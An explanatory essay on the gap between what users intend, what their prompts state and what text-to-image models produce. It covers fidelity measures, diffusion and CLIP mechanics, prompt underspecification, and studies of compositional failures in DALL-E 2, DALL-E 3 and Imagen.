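# The gap between what users mean, what they write and what generative models produce

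## Intent, prompt and output, and how text becomes an image

Text-to-image generators are programs that make a picture from a written request. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people make more than 3 billion images a week with the company's models. The picture often differs from the one the person had in mind, and researchers disagree about why. Some blame the request, because it leaves most of the picture undescribed, while others blame the generator. One explanation is that generators do not combine words as people do. Another is that they have learned which things appear together without learning what those things are. The most hopeful explanation is that their command of language is still too weak, and that better language models will close the gap.

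An invented example shows how the blame can be divided. A café owner wants a picture for the menu and types "a cup of tea with no sugar". Suppose the owner has ten equally important details in mind, and the seven-word prompt states four of them.

| What the owner wants | Stated in the prompt? | Shown in the image? |
|---|---|---|
| A cup | Yes | Yes |
| Tea in the cup | Yes | Yes |
| One cup only | Yes | Yes |
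| No sugar | Yes | No: a bowl of sugar cubes stands beside the cup |
| A photograph, not a drawing | No | Yes |
| No milk in the tea | No | Yes |
| The café's own blue china | No | No |
| A plain, pale background | No | No |
| A view from above | No | No |
| An upright format, to fit the menu column | No | No |

The *intent* is everything the owner wants from the picture, including what the owner has not said or has not yet worked out. The *prompt* is the seven words, and the *output* is the image. *Prompt fidelity* is the share of the details stated in the prompt that the output shows, here three of four, or 75%. *Intent fidelity* is the share of all the wanted details that the output shows, here five of ten, or 50%. Of the five missing details, one was in the prompt but not in the image, and the owner never mentioned the other four.

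A line of arithmetic connects the two measures. Let *a* be the share of the wanted details that the user states, *p* the prompt fidelity, and *d* the share of the unstated details that the model happens to get right. Then

$$\text{intent fidelity} = a\,p + (1-a)\,d$$

For the café this is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.5. A model that carried out every stated detail would raise the result to only 60%. An owner who stated all ten details to the existing model would get 75% if the model handled a long prompt as well as a short one, which would need testing. A user who already states nine details in ten gets about 71% from the existing model and would get 93% from one that carried out every stated detail, while stating the last detail would add only four points. Whether improving the model or the prompt helps more therefore depends on three quantities, which will differ between a novice with a vague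 idea and a designer with a page of specifications.

Equal weights are a simplification, since an owner who is illustrating the unsweetened tea cares far more about the sugar than about the background. In *Intent Signal Theory*, a framework for text models, Peng (2026) gives each detail a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and then calculates the weighted share that the prompt states and the weighted share that the output gets right. If the absence of sugar has a weight of 0.37 and each of the other nine details has a weight of 0.07, the same image scores 35% instead of 50%.

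Peng also distinguishes between filling a slot and filling it with the right content. For example, a user who has business clients in mind asks for a competitive analysis of a product and receives a polished one about the consumer market. The analysis has every expected part, but the content is wrong. This problem is harder to avoid with images than with text. A writer can leave out the colour of a cup, but a photograph of the cup shows some colour, against some background, from some angle. An image therefore looks complete even if the user would have chosen many of its details differently.

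An *underspecified prompt* is one that many different outputs would satisfy, only some of which the user wants. Nearly every prompt is underspecified to some degree. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, point out that any description of reasonable length omits much of what a realistic scene contains. For example, "A robot and its pet in a tree" leaves open the kind of pet, the viewpoint and the visual style. An omission causes a problem only when the user has a preference about the missing detail and the output doesn't match it.

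The café owner got a photograph and milkless tea without asking because the usual choices in the training data happened to be what the owner wanted. Peng would call these details public. The blue china is private, since nothing in the prompt or the training data points to it. Peng states as a theorem that a model with only the prompt and its training to go on cannot recover a private detail, whatever its size. The theorem rests on the data processing inequality, a result in information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. It is close to true by definition, because Peng defines a private detail as one that the prompt and training do not reveal. It still limits what larger models can do. They can learn more of the usual choices, but the café owner has to supply the colour of the china in the prompt, in a reference photo or in the answer to a question. In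 Peng's own tests of text models, 68.5% of the combinations of detail, model and language were private. That share depends on the tasks and on Peng's eight-part scheme for dividing up an intent, so it does not carry over to pictures.

### The problem in formal terms

Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, put the user's problem into one formula. The user has a hidden intent θ*, which fixes the wanted subject, style, composition and mood. The user writes a prompt *x*. The model, written π, does not map that prompt to one fixed picture: it draws an image *y* at random from a range of possible images, some more likely than others, and π(*y*|*x*) is the probability of getting *y* from *x*. A function *U* scores how well an image serves the intent. The best prompt *x*\* is then

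$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,U_{\theta^*}(y)\,\right]$$

Here 𝒳 is the set of all possible prompts, 𝔼 is the average over the images the model might draw, and "arg max" gives the prompt with the highest average. In the café example, *U* could be intent fidelity. If four runs of the same prompt gave images scoring 40%, 50%, 50% and 60%, the owner would estimate that prompt's value at 50% and look for a better prompt.

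Under this formula, the best prompt is the string of words that yields the best pictures from this particular model, even if another string describes the wish more accurately. If the word "sugar" tends to bring sugar into the image even after "no", then *x*\* will leave the word out, although the absence of sugar is part of the intent. If the model cannot draw something at all, even the best available prompt will fail.

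Neither the user nor the system can solve this problem alone. The user does not know π (how the model will interpret a given wording), and the system does not know θ*. Wen and colleagues describe people who refine their prompts by hand as trying to learn π by trial and error. *Prompt rewriting*, in which a system expands or changes the user's prompt before generating, uses knowledge of π, but the rewriter has only the original prompt and must fill the gaps with what people in general tend to like. Wen and colleagues propose showing the user pictures to choose between, which gives the system information about θ*.

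Both this formula and Peng's framework treat the intent as settled before the user writes anything. Peng lists this as an assumption, but it is doubtful for many real requests. An owner who has never thought about the camera angle may form a preference only after seeing the wrong one, and Wen and colleagues themselves report that their participants discovered preferences they could not at first put into words. The assumption matters little for a single prompt and a single image. Over a series of attempts, however, θ* may change, so an image that would have scored well at the start can disappoint the user by the end. Some wishes are also firm but hard to put into words. OpenAI added a drawing tool to ChatGPT in September 2026 on the grounds that a sketch is sometimes the clearest way to explain an idea.

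### How a diffusion model makes an image

How the model turns *x* into *y* depends on its design. Most research on misread prompts concerns *diffusion models*, which make an image by removing noise step by step, guided by the encoded prompt.

Developers train image generators on large collections of captioned images, and everything a generator learns about words comes from those captions. *Image Modeling* (Tekalp, 2026), a survey of the field, describes training sets from the web with billions of image-caption pairs. Some captions describe what is visible, while others name the sitter or the occasion. Hutchinson and colleagues note that web images are often only loosely related to their text.

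*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains the training. A program adds random noise to a clean image in many small steps, typically 1,000. The image first becomes grainy and eventually looks like television static. A neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, receives a noisy image, its noise level and the caption, and predicts the noise that was added. The training procedure then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the predicted noise and the actual noise. This score does not measure whether a picture matches its caption, so the caption affects training only to the extent that it helps the network predict noise.

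To generate a picture, the system starts from random noise alone. The network predicts the noise, the system removes part of it, and the cycle repeats until a clean image emerges. The same prompt with different starting noise gives a different picture, which is why π(*y*|*x*) is a spread of possible images. The starting noise and the regularities of the training images determine the details that the prompt leaves open. To save computation, many systems do this on a compressed version of the image and expand it at the end. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Newer open models such as FLUX follow a straighter path from noise to image and, according to Tekalp, can finish in as few as four to ten steps.

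The generator's *text encoder* turns the prompt into numbers the image-making part can use. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. Because the encoder processes the whole prompt together, the embedding of "sugar" can differ between "with sugar" and "no sugar". Whether this difference helps the rest of the system depends on what the encoder has learned.

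One common encoder comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), a model that OpenAI trained to place images and texts in the same embedding space. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Its training takes a batch of image–caption pairs, say 1,000 of them, and computes the similarity of every image to every caption. It then adjusts both encoders so that the 1,000 true pairs score high and the 999,000 mismatched ones score low, which is why the method is called contrastive. After training, the similarity of two embeddings is a rough measure of how well a text fits an image, so researchers also use CLIP to grade the output of generators. The training rewards the encoders only for capturing distinctions that help pick the right caption out of the batch.

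Language models, which are trained on far more text than captions contain, can replace CLIP as the text encoder. *GEAR*, a June 2026 paper on image synthesis, used the same small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, as the encoder for every generator in its main comparison.

The encoded prompt then has to reach the right parts of the picture. Most diffusion models of the Stable Diffusion type do this by *cross-attention*. At each step, every location *i* in the unfinished image produces a list of numbers called a query, *q<sub>i</sub>*. Every token *j* of the prompt supplies two lists, a key *k<sub>j</sub>* and a value *v<sub>j</sub>*. The closer the query matches the key, the more of that token's value flows into that location:

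$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{m})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{m})}, \qquad \text{text information at } i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j$$

The number *m* is the length of the lists, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a workable range. The weights *w<sub>ij</sub>* at any location add up to 1, so more weight for one token leaves less for the others. The token "cup" should get most of the weight where the outline of a cup is forming. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) explains that the queries come from the evolving image and the keys and values come from the text, so the system recalculates at every step which words affect which places.

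Given the prompt "a red cup and a blue plate", the model has to make the cup red. No separate part of the network records which adjective belongs to which noun, so the embeddings and attention weights have to preserve that pairing. The word "no" is a token with a key and a value like any other, and it keeps sugar out of the picture only if training has given it that effect.

With the prompt connected in this way, generators still tend to produce pictures only loosely related to it. The standard remedy is *classifier-free guidance*. During training, developers leave out the caption at random for some of the images, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without text. During generation the network runs twice at each step, and the system combines the results:

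$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\left[\,\epsilon(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, t, \varnothing)\,\right]$$

The symbol *z<sub>t</sub>* stands for the noisy image at step *t*, *c* for the encoded prompt and ∅ for an empty prompt. Each *ε* is a prediction of the noise, and *ε̃* is the combined prediction that the system uses. The bracket holds the difference that the prompt makes, and the guidance scale *s* multiplies it. At *s* = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at *s* = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prediction with the prompt. In practice *s* is greater than 1. Suppose that for one pixel the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. At *s* = 5 the system uses 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7, a value well beyond either prediction. (Tekalp writes the same rule with a scale *w*, where *s* = 1 + *w*.)

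Guidance brings the image closer to the prompt but, according to Aboulalaâ, loses some diversity. This loss affects the part of the intent that the user left unstated. A user who left six details open and asks for four images would gain from seeing four different guesses, but strong guidance makes the guesses more alike. If the network links a word to the wrong meaning, the bracket contains that error, and a higher *s* enlarges it too.

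### Images from inside a language model

Other generators build a picture the way a language model writes a sentence, one piece after another. A compressor first learns to turn any image into a grid of codes from a fixed list. Tekalp's survey gives 32 by 32 codes as a typical size. A second network then predicts the codes in order, usually from the top left to the bottom right, basing each one on the prompt and the codes already in place. A decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels. OpenAI's first DALL·E worked like this, and *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) counts these generators as one of the field's four main families, alongside diffusion. Guidance can also be used with them, and *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (2026) is about this use.

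Once images are represented as codes, a single network can process words and images in one sequence. A large language model can then generate the image itself, using the prompt and the earlier conversation, without needing a text encoder to pass the prompt to a separate image generator. However, some models that generate images code by code still receive the prompt through a separate encoder, including those in the *GEAR* comparison.

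A language model can also call a separate image model as a tool. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) describes this arrangement in OpenAI's services, where GPT-4o can pass a request to the image model GPT Image 1. The same paper notes that DALL·E 3 automatically revises prompts before generating an image. In such systems, the image model may never receive the user's own words. Prompt fidelity still means fidelity to those words, so an image that perfectly matches a bad rewrite counts as a failure.

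OpenAI has not disclosed which of these designs its 2026 image models follow. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April, mentions a mode that reasons and searches the web before drawing, but does not explain how the model draws. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for the models released in September, names the broad kinds of training data but does not describe the design either. The trade news site Neurohive reports in *ChatGPT Images 2.0* that the research lead Boyuan Chen said the company had rebuilt the April model from scratch, but declined to say whether it removes noise or predicts codes in sequence. *PaintBench* (2026), a test of image editing, classes that model and Google's Nano Banana models as "native multimodal generators", separate from open diffusion models such as FLUX. This label is not evidence of how the commercial models work, because the researchers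 had access to them only through the companies' paid interfaces. Researchers can inspect an open model's embeddings and attention weights to look for the step at which a detail disappeared, whereas outsiders can test OpenAI's models by changing the prompt and counting the errors in the pictures.

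## The view that prompts leave out what matters

One explanation of the gap is that most of the trouble comes from details users leave out of their prompts, so a picture is likely to disappoint its user even if it matches the prompt. Counting the errors in a picture misses this problem because it works only for details that someone wrote down.

A picture has to show details that a sentence can leave out. Hutchinson and colleagues give the example of "a man counting money in a car". A picture of this has to show a particular kind of banknote and, unless the framing hides it, a steering wheel on either the left or the right.

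The philosopher Fred Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, defined this difference precisely. He says a signal carries a fact in digital form if it carries no more specific information about its subject, and in analog form if it does. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" is digital, while a photograph of the cup carries the same fact in analog form because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is. Some of this extra detail is unavoidable. A speaker can say that a yellow ball lies between a red one and a blue one without mentioning which side the blue ball is on, but anyone who draws the three balls has to choose a side.

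Turning a prompt into a picture therefore always adds content that the prompt does not supply. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) used a language model to write prompts that deliberately omit attributes such as gender, hair colour, viewpoint and time of day, to study how diffusion models fill them in.

### Ambiguity and omission

Some prompts have more than one meaning. In "a cat chasing a mouse on a skateboard", an example from Hutchinson and colleagues, the skateboard may carry the cat, the mouse or both. The bat in "The man picked up the bat" may be an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and "three people holding a large book" may call for one book or three. Other prompts have a clear meaning but omit details. A prompt for a monkey cutting a cake may not mention what the monkey cuts with, and a prompt for breakfast may not mention the country, though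 what counts as breakfast depends on it. Even a stated style can be unclear, since someone who asks for "a painting of a horse" may want an image in a painted style or an image of a painting in its frame.

Only some of these examples support blaming the prompt. Nobody could tell from the sentence alone which kind of bat the man picked up, so a model that draws the wrong one has not misread the sentence. But Hutchinson and colleagues also list what they call unmarked defaults, such as the assumption that people in a picture wear clothes. Any ordinary reader would make these assumptions, so a model that got them wrong would be at fault even though the user never mentioned them.

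Hutchinson and colleagues propose two ways to handle an ambiguous prompt. Under one, "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", the picture should be as vague as the prompt, ideally fitting exactly the scenes that the prompt fits. A system could blur objects that the prompt does not mention, draw stick figures, or turn a person away from the viewer to avoid inventing a face. Dretske's example of the three balls shows the limit of this approach, because a blur heavy enough to hide which side the blue ball was on would also hide the colours that the speaker stated.

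Under "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", the system produces a set of images that covers the possible interpretations. Hutchinson and colleagues expect this to be more practical, since a picture often cannot reproduce ambiguous grammar or word meanings. Four images are enough for the three readings of the skateboard sentence, but a prompt that leaves ten independent two-way choices open has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible combinations, and four images would miss nearly all of them. Someone then has to decide which possibilities to include, and for a prompt such as "a boss", that decision determines what kinds of people appear.

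### From a wish to a prompt

Researchers in human-computer interaction named this sort of loss long before image generators existed. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) described two gulfs between a person and a machine. The *gulf of execution* separates the person's goals from the commands that the machine accepts. The *gulf of evaluation* separates what the machine displays from what the person needs to know to judge the result. For example, if an operator wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises but the only meter shows the current level, the operator has to work out the rate from successive readings. A display of the rate would remove that effort.

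*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) argues that prompting moves the user's difficulty to an earlier point, even though typing a wish in ordinary words seems to close the gulf of execution. In Norman's seven-stage model of how people use machines, users form an intention after setting a goal and before specifying the actions. Designers could usually take this stage for granted, since someone who clicks "Bold" already knows which words should be bold. A user who types "Write a toast for Taylor" may have a goal without having thought about the length, the tone or how much to say about Taylor's retirement. The *gulf of envisioning* is the distance between such a starting intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with it.

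Subramonyam and colleagues divide this gulf into three gaps. In the *capability gap*, the user does not know how to set up the task so that the model can do it. In the *instruction gap*, the user does not know which words will get the model to do the task. In the *intentionality gap*, the user does not know what to expect of the output and so has no standard for judging it. The café owner, for example, may not know whether the generator can copy the café's china from a photograph, which wording will keep the sugar out, or whether a better picture was possible. Subramonyam and Seifert (2025) use two of these names differently in *Envisioning*, where "capability gap" means not knowing what to expect and "intentionality gap" means not knowing what the task should be.

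A better meter solves the water-tank operator's problem. The café owner, however, can see every detail of the picture and still not know whether to ask for another, because no display can supply a standard that the user never formed.

The account is a theory about text models, and only part of it supports blaming the prompt. Subramonyam and colleagues attribute the instruction gap partly to the models, because small changes in wording that a person would tolerate can produce very different outputs. The other two gaps lie mainly on the user's side. Wen and colleagues have since applied all three gaps to image generation, in a questionnaire with statements such as "The system helped me clarify what I wanted from the image".

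Writing a prompt with little detail can also be a sensible choice. As Subramonyam and colleagues point out, planning a toast in detail takes effort, and a generic toast is often good enough. Such prompts become a problem when the user wants something better, because people tend to fixate on the first version they see and make small repairs to it without exploring alternatives.

### What a listener supplies

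People also leave most things unsaid when they talk to one another, usually without harm. The philosopher Paul Grice explained how this works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, he distinguished what a sentence means in general from what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. This resembles the difference between a prompt and the intent behind it.

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, proposed that listeners work out what a speaker means by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. His *cooperative principle* is that each contribution should suit the accepted purpose of the conversation at that point. Its more specific maxims are to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, to say only what one has good reason to believe, to be relevant, and to be clear. In one of his examples, a driver beside a stopped car says, "I am out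 of petrol", and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by has not said that the garage is open, but the remark would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought it was closed, and nothing suggests that the passer-by is being unhelpful. The driver can therefore conclude that the passer-by thinks the garage may be open and have petrol to sell.

The maxim about quantity makes short requests reasonable. A café owner who asked a photographer for a picture of a cup of tea, and added that the cup should stand the right way up, would sound odd. The maxim also gives the photographer something to reason from. If the owner did not mention the china, the owner either has no preference or thinks the choice is obvious. To decide between these, the photographer needs information from outside the sentence. Grice lists five things that a hearer relies on, and a lone prompt provides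 few of them:

| What the hearer relies on | A photographer working in the café | A model that receives only the seven-word prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The usual meaning of the words, and what they refer to | Knows both | Has whatever training taught it about the words |
| The cooperative principle and its maxims | Assumes that the owner mentions what matters | Follows them only if training produced that behaviour |
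| The context | Sees the menu and the room | Has nothing beyond the prompt |
| Other background knowledge | Knows about tea, and about this café | Has general regularities about tea |
| The fact that both sides have all this and know it | Can usually take it for granted | Neither side can count on it |

The last row is a problem for the owner as well as the model, because an owner who does not know what the model will take for granted cannot tell what is safe to omit. Clark and Murphy note in *Audience design in meaning and reference* (1982) that speakers fit their remarks to particular listeners. A speaker can point at an empty chair and say "That woman is named Veronica" if the listeners know who was just sitting there.

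Conversation also lets people repair misunderstandings. *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) discusses an exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She checks the last few words, he confirms them, and then she answers. A user who types one prompt and receives one picture learns of a misunderstanding only from the finished picture. The difference is smaller with chat systems that keep the earlier conversation and accept photographs or sketches, which give the model some of the missing context.

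### Evidence from prompt logs

If omissions cause much of the gap, we would expect users to go back and add detail. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023) studied logs from early public generators, including about 145,000 prompts to Midjourney and 2.2 million to Stable Diffusion. The median prompt had 20 terms on Midjourney and 26 on Stable Diffusion, compared with about two for a web search. The median session, defined as a series of prompts from one user no more than 30 minutes apart, had four prompts on Midjourney and five on Stable Diffusion, compared with one query for web search. These users already wrote much more than a bare request, and many still needed or wanted several attempts.

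*Position* (2026) argues that ordinary language should not fully replace formal languages. It interprets Midjourney logs collected by Don-Yehiya and colleagues as evidence that users at first assume the model will infer what they want, then write longer, more explicit prompts as the exchange goes on.

The same logs also contain evidence against the models. Users gradually adopt "magic words" such as "4k" and "artstation", which improve the images regardless of the words' ordinary meaning. A user who adds "artstation" has learned how the generator responds and may not be asking for anything new. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes similar formulaic style tags in other prompt collections.

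The evidence that longer prompts work better is weak. In a third collection, Xie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.197 between a prompt's length and the rating of its images, so length accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. The raters scored the images' aesthetic quality rather than how well they matched what the prompt's writer wanted.

In many revisions, users were exploring alternatives rather than correcting the prompt. Xie and colleagues looked at consecutive prompts that differed by a single term and listed the 30 most common replacements on each system. They judged that 33 of these 60 replacements showed signs of exploration, such as "man" to "woman", "red" to "blue" and "dog" to "cat". Someone who asks for a dog and then a cat may not have decided which they want, and may have no complaint about the image of the dog.

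*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, November 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, offers terms for these differences. An unmentioned detail is *underconstrained* if any reasonable choice would satisfy the user. It is *underexpressed* if the user has a specific answer in mind but hasn't conveyed it. It is *indeterminate* if the user has no answer yet but would accept some options and reject others on seeing them. For the café owner, the direction of the cup's handle might be underconstrained, and the blue china is underexpressed. The camera angle is indeterminate if the owner has never thought about it.

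The distinction limits what better prompting could achieve. The owner could have mentioned the blue china, but nobody can write down a preference that does not yet exist, so a clarifying question may have to help the user form one. Ram and colleagues found that underconstrained and indeterminate details together made up a large part of the cases they reviewed. They coded the assumptions about users built into each system, so the finding is evidence about what designers assume, not about how often users are undecided.

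### The comparison with human illustrators

People sometimes brief human illustrators in a sentence or two and get what they wanted, so the shortness of the request is unlikely to be the main problem.

Professional advice, however, is to give illustrators more than a short brief. Content Manual's *working with illustrator* recommends specifying the purpose, subject, type of illustration, intended use and size, and supplying preliminary sketches and style examples. Folio Art's *How to get the best out of an illustrator* says that clients who do not know what they want can choose between several sketches. Illustrators Australia's *commissioning guidelines* tell clients to give feedback on rough sketches and to expect one or two alterations within the agreed price. These guides describe a process with several chances to catch a misunderstanding before the final artwork, but they do not measure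 how often short briefs succeed.

Short messages also work better between people with a shared history. In the experiment in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019), one participant repeatedly described the same set of abstract figures to a partner, who had to pick them out. The descriptions became shorter over the rounds, and speakers adjusted how much they shortened a description just after the partner chose the wrong figure. *From partners to populations* (2021) calls this shortening the best-known result of such games and traces it to experiments from 1964. Similarly, an illustrator may understand a regular client's one-line request because the client has sent longer ones for years.

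Part of the objection still holds. An illustrator who had never met the café owner would know to leave out the sugar, because the owner stated that detail. The generator's failure to leave it out is therefore a failure of the model.

Even so, omissions account for four of the café owner's five missing details. For a user of the same model who states nine details in ten, they account for less than a quarter of the gap, or about 7 of the 29 percentage points by which the image falls short. The claim that most of the gap arises before the model reads anything is therefore plausible for people who write brief prompts about pictures they care about, but much less plausible for people who already specify nearly everything.

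If this view is right, users' complaints should shift from stated details to unstated ones as models improve. A photograph of the blue china should also help the café owner more than a model that follows the same seven-word prompt better. A model that followed the prompt perfectly would leave out the sugar cubes, but it would still show the tea in the wrong china and from the wrong angle. Another owner might type the same prompt with white china in mind, and no single picture of one cup could satisfy both owners.

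## The view that models do not combine words as people do

The prompt ruled out the sugar cubes beside the café owner's tea, but not the wrong china. Some researchers think errors like the sugar cubes reveal a deeper fault than anything a user leaves unsaid. They argue that generators register the words in a prompt but often lose the relations between them.

Proponents of this view argue that models lack *compositionality*, the way the meaning of a phrase depends on its words and their arrangement. "An astronaut riding a horse" and "a horse riding an astronaut" contain the same five words but describe different scenes. A system that kept only an unordered list of the words (a *bag of words*) could not tell the two prompts apart.

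If the text encoder gave both prompts the same embedding, the generator would draw from the same range of images for both. Suppose 95% of those images showed the astronaut on top and 5% showed the horse on top. The first prompt would succeed 95% of the time and the second 5%. The two success rates could not add up to more than 100%, whatever the split. Someone who tried only the first prompt would conclude that the generator had understood it.

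### Why training may not teach word order

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) explain how CLIP's contrastive training could lead it to ignore word order. Suppose one image in a batch of 1,000 shows an astronaut on a horse, and the other 999 captions describe things like birthday cakes and parked lorries. The words "astronaut" and "horse" are enough to pick out the right caption. Word order would help only if another caption in the batch used the same words in different roles, which is rare in captions collected from the web. An encoder that ignores word order can therefore score almost as well as one that uses it, so training does little to make the encoder learn it.

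To test how much word order matters, Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled all the words in a standard set of captions and had several models find the right caption for each photo. BLIP, another model that matches images with text, ranked a right caption first for 81% of the photos when the words were in order and for 69% when they were shuffled. CLIP fell from 50% to 34%. With thousands of captions to choose from, 34% is far above chance, so most of the task can be done without word order. But CLIP also got about a third fewer photos right, which is hard to explain if its encoder ignores order altogether.

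In other tests, every wrong caption was close to the right one. For a photo of a horse eating grass, the model had to choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP did only a little better than guessing. Yuksekgonul and colleagues then trained it further on batches that included similar photos and captions with swapped words.

| Test | Guessing | CLIP | CLIP after the extra training |
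|---|---|---|---|
| Which object has which role | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Which property belongs to which object | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| The original caption among four scrambled versions | 20% | 46% | 86% |

The improvement supports the diagnosis because it came from changing the training examples, not the network. But it is less impressive than the 81% average suggests. Accuracy rose from 58% to 97% for "sitting on" but only from 49% to 50% for "to the left of". The average weights all relations equally, even though left and right make up nearly two-thirds of the test cases for roles. Some of the gain may come from learning which sentences are plausible. A model can reject a sentence in which a chair sits on a woman without using the photo, but a cup is as likely to be to the left of a plate as to the right.

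These tests also measure how well CLIP compares a text with an image, which is a step that a generator does not use when it receives the encoded prompt. The text embedding might preserve word order even if the comparison fails to use it. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) draws this distinction in its title. So evidence about generators has to come from the pictures they produce.

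### Experiments with DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in April 2022, relied on CLIP. Within weeks, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) tested it with 14 deliberately difficult prompts and collected ten images for each, reporting the results in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*. Five prompts produced at least one fully correct image, but none produced ten. When a prompt named two or three objects, the images almost always contained all of them. A property in the prompt usually appeared somewhere in the picture, but sometimes on the wrong object, a mistake that a generator working from a bag of words would also make.

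Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, used much simpler prompts so that complexity could not explain the failures. They chose 15 basic relations from research on human cognition. Eight were physical, such as "in", "on" and "under", and seven involved an agent, such as "pushing" and "helping". For each relation they drew five random pairs from a list of 12 objects and agents, which gave 75 prompts such as "a box on a knife". They collected 18 images per prompt, 1,350 in all, and showed them in grids to 169 people, who selected the images that matched the prompt.

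On average, the judges accepted 22% of the images, with 17% for physical relations and 28% for those with an agent. "Touching" had the highest average, at 42%, but "a child touching a bowl" scored 87% and "a monkey touching an iguana" scored 11%. Conwell and Ullman argue that a system that understood the relation would apply it to any pair, so the high score probably reflects what the training images happened to contain. They add that DALL-E 2 easily drew "a spoon in a cup" but not "a cup on a spoon". That pair is a weaker test than the horse and the astronaut, because it changes the preposition as well as the order.

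The experiment had no human drawings for comparison, so the score that a competent artist would have received is unknown. But people seem very unlikely to reject four in five of an artist's attempts to draw a box on a knife.

Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, examined another rule of ordinary language, that each word has one role in a sentence. Someone who hears "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium" may think of the animal or the wooden stick, but not both. DALL-E 2 drew both in 11 of 12 images. Across 17 prompts with ambiguous words, 80% of the images showed two senses of the same word. These images are wrong even though the prompts are ambiguous, because no reading calls for both senses.

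Properties also leaked from one object to another. "A fish and a gold ingot" produced golden fish, while "a fish and an ingot" did not. Across six such pairs of prompts, the leaked property appeared in 97% of the images for the test prompts and 15% for the controls. In ten more pairs, one object affected the look of another. For example, "a zebra and a street" produced a pedestrian crossing, while "a zebra and a gravel street" did not. This effect appeared in 92.5% of the images for the test prompts and 6.6% for the controls. The controls make it unlikely that DALL-E 2 just tended to draw golden fish and pedestrian crossings. But Rassin and colleagues chose words that would bring out the fault, so these figures are not error rates for everyday prompts. Writing "a fruit bat" was enough to remove the baseball bat.

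One of their results cannot be explained by treating the prompt as a bag of words. "A tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" produced both a bird and a construction crane, whereas "a bird and a construction site" did not. Neither prompt contains the word "crane", so the description of the bird must have evoked the machine through an association the generator had learned.

### Relations, negation and number in DALL-E 3

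OpenAI trained its next model, DALL-E 3, on more detailed captions. *Relations, Negations, and Numbers* (Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman, 2024) reports a test of the model with 178 judges. For most of the prompts, the researchers told the system to skip its usual rewriting. The judges accepted 45% of the images for simple physical relations, compared with 17% for DALL-E 2 on similar prompts.

The system did much worse with negation. Requests for "something that is not" a named thing, such as a snail or a potato, succeeded 12% of the time as written and 41% when the system was free to rewrite them. The researchers estimated that only 13% of the rewrites replaced the unwanted thing with something else, such as an apple for a potato. Another 71% still mentioned the unwanted thing while suggesting other objects, and it often stayed in the picture. The café owner's sugar cubes fit this pattern,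 since a list of the words in the prompt includes "sugar" whether or not the owner wants any.

For prompts with numbers, the match between prompt and image fell from about 75% for one object to about 9% for six, with a marked drop at four. This is weaker evidence for the bag-of-words account, because "six potatoes" keeps its meaning when the words are reversed. The failure must come from how the generator handles "six".

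To supply the structure that generators may lack, Conwell and colleagues tried a system in which GPT-4 first plans the scene as labelled boxes and a version of Stable Diffusion then fills them in. Its images matched the requested relations only 29% of the time, compared with 45% for DALL-E 3 on the same relations. The boxes could not represent a blanket hiding a potato, and the system scored 14% on "covering", compared with DALL-E 3's 54%. The two systems also use different image models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the plan, but it does show that a plan can leave out the relation the prompt asks for.

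### Parts and wholes

In *Horse rides astronaut* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus based a general argument about language understanding on a reversed prompt. Imagen, a generator that Google promoted for its deep understanding of language, drew an astronaut riding a horse but failed in all four published attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut. It could draw the scene when a user reworded the request to put the horse on the astronaut's shoulders. Since Imagen was evidently able to make the picture, Marcus concluded that the fault lay in the connection between language and images. He also came to suspect that the original success might owe more to something like keyword matching than to grammar. In his view, a system that understood language would derive the meaning of the whole phrase from its parts and their syntax.

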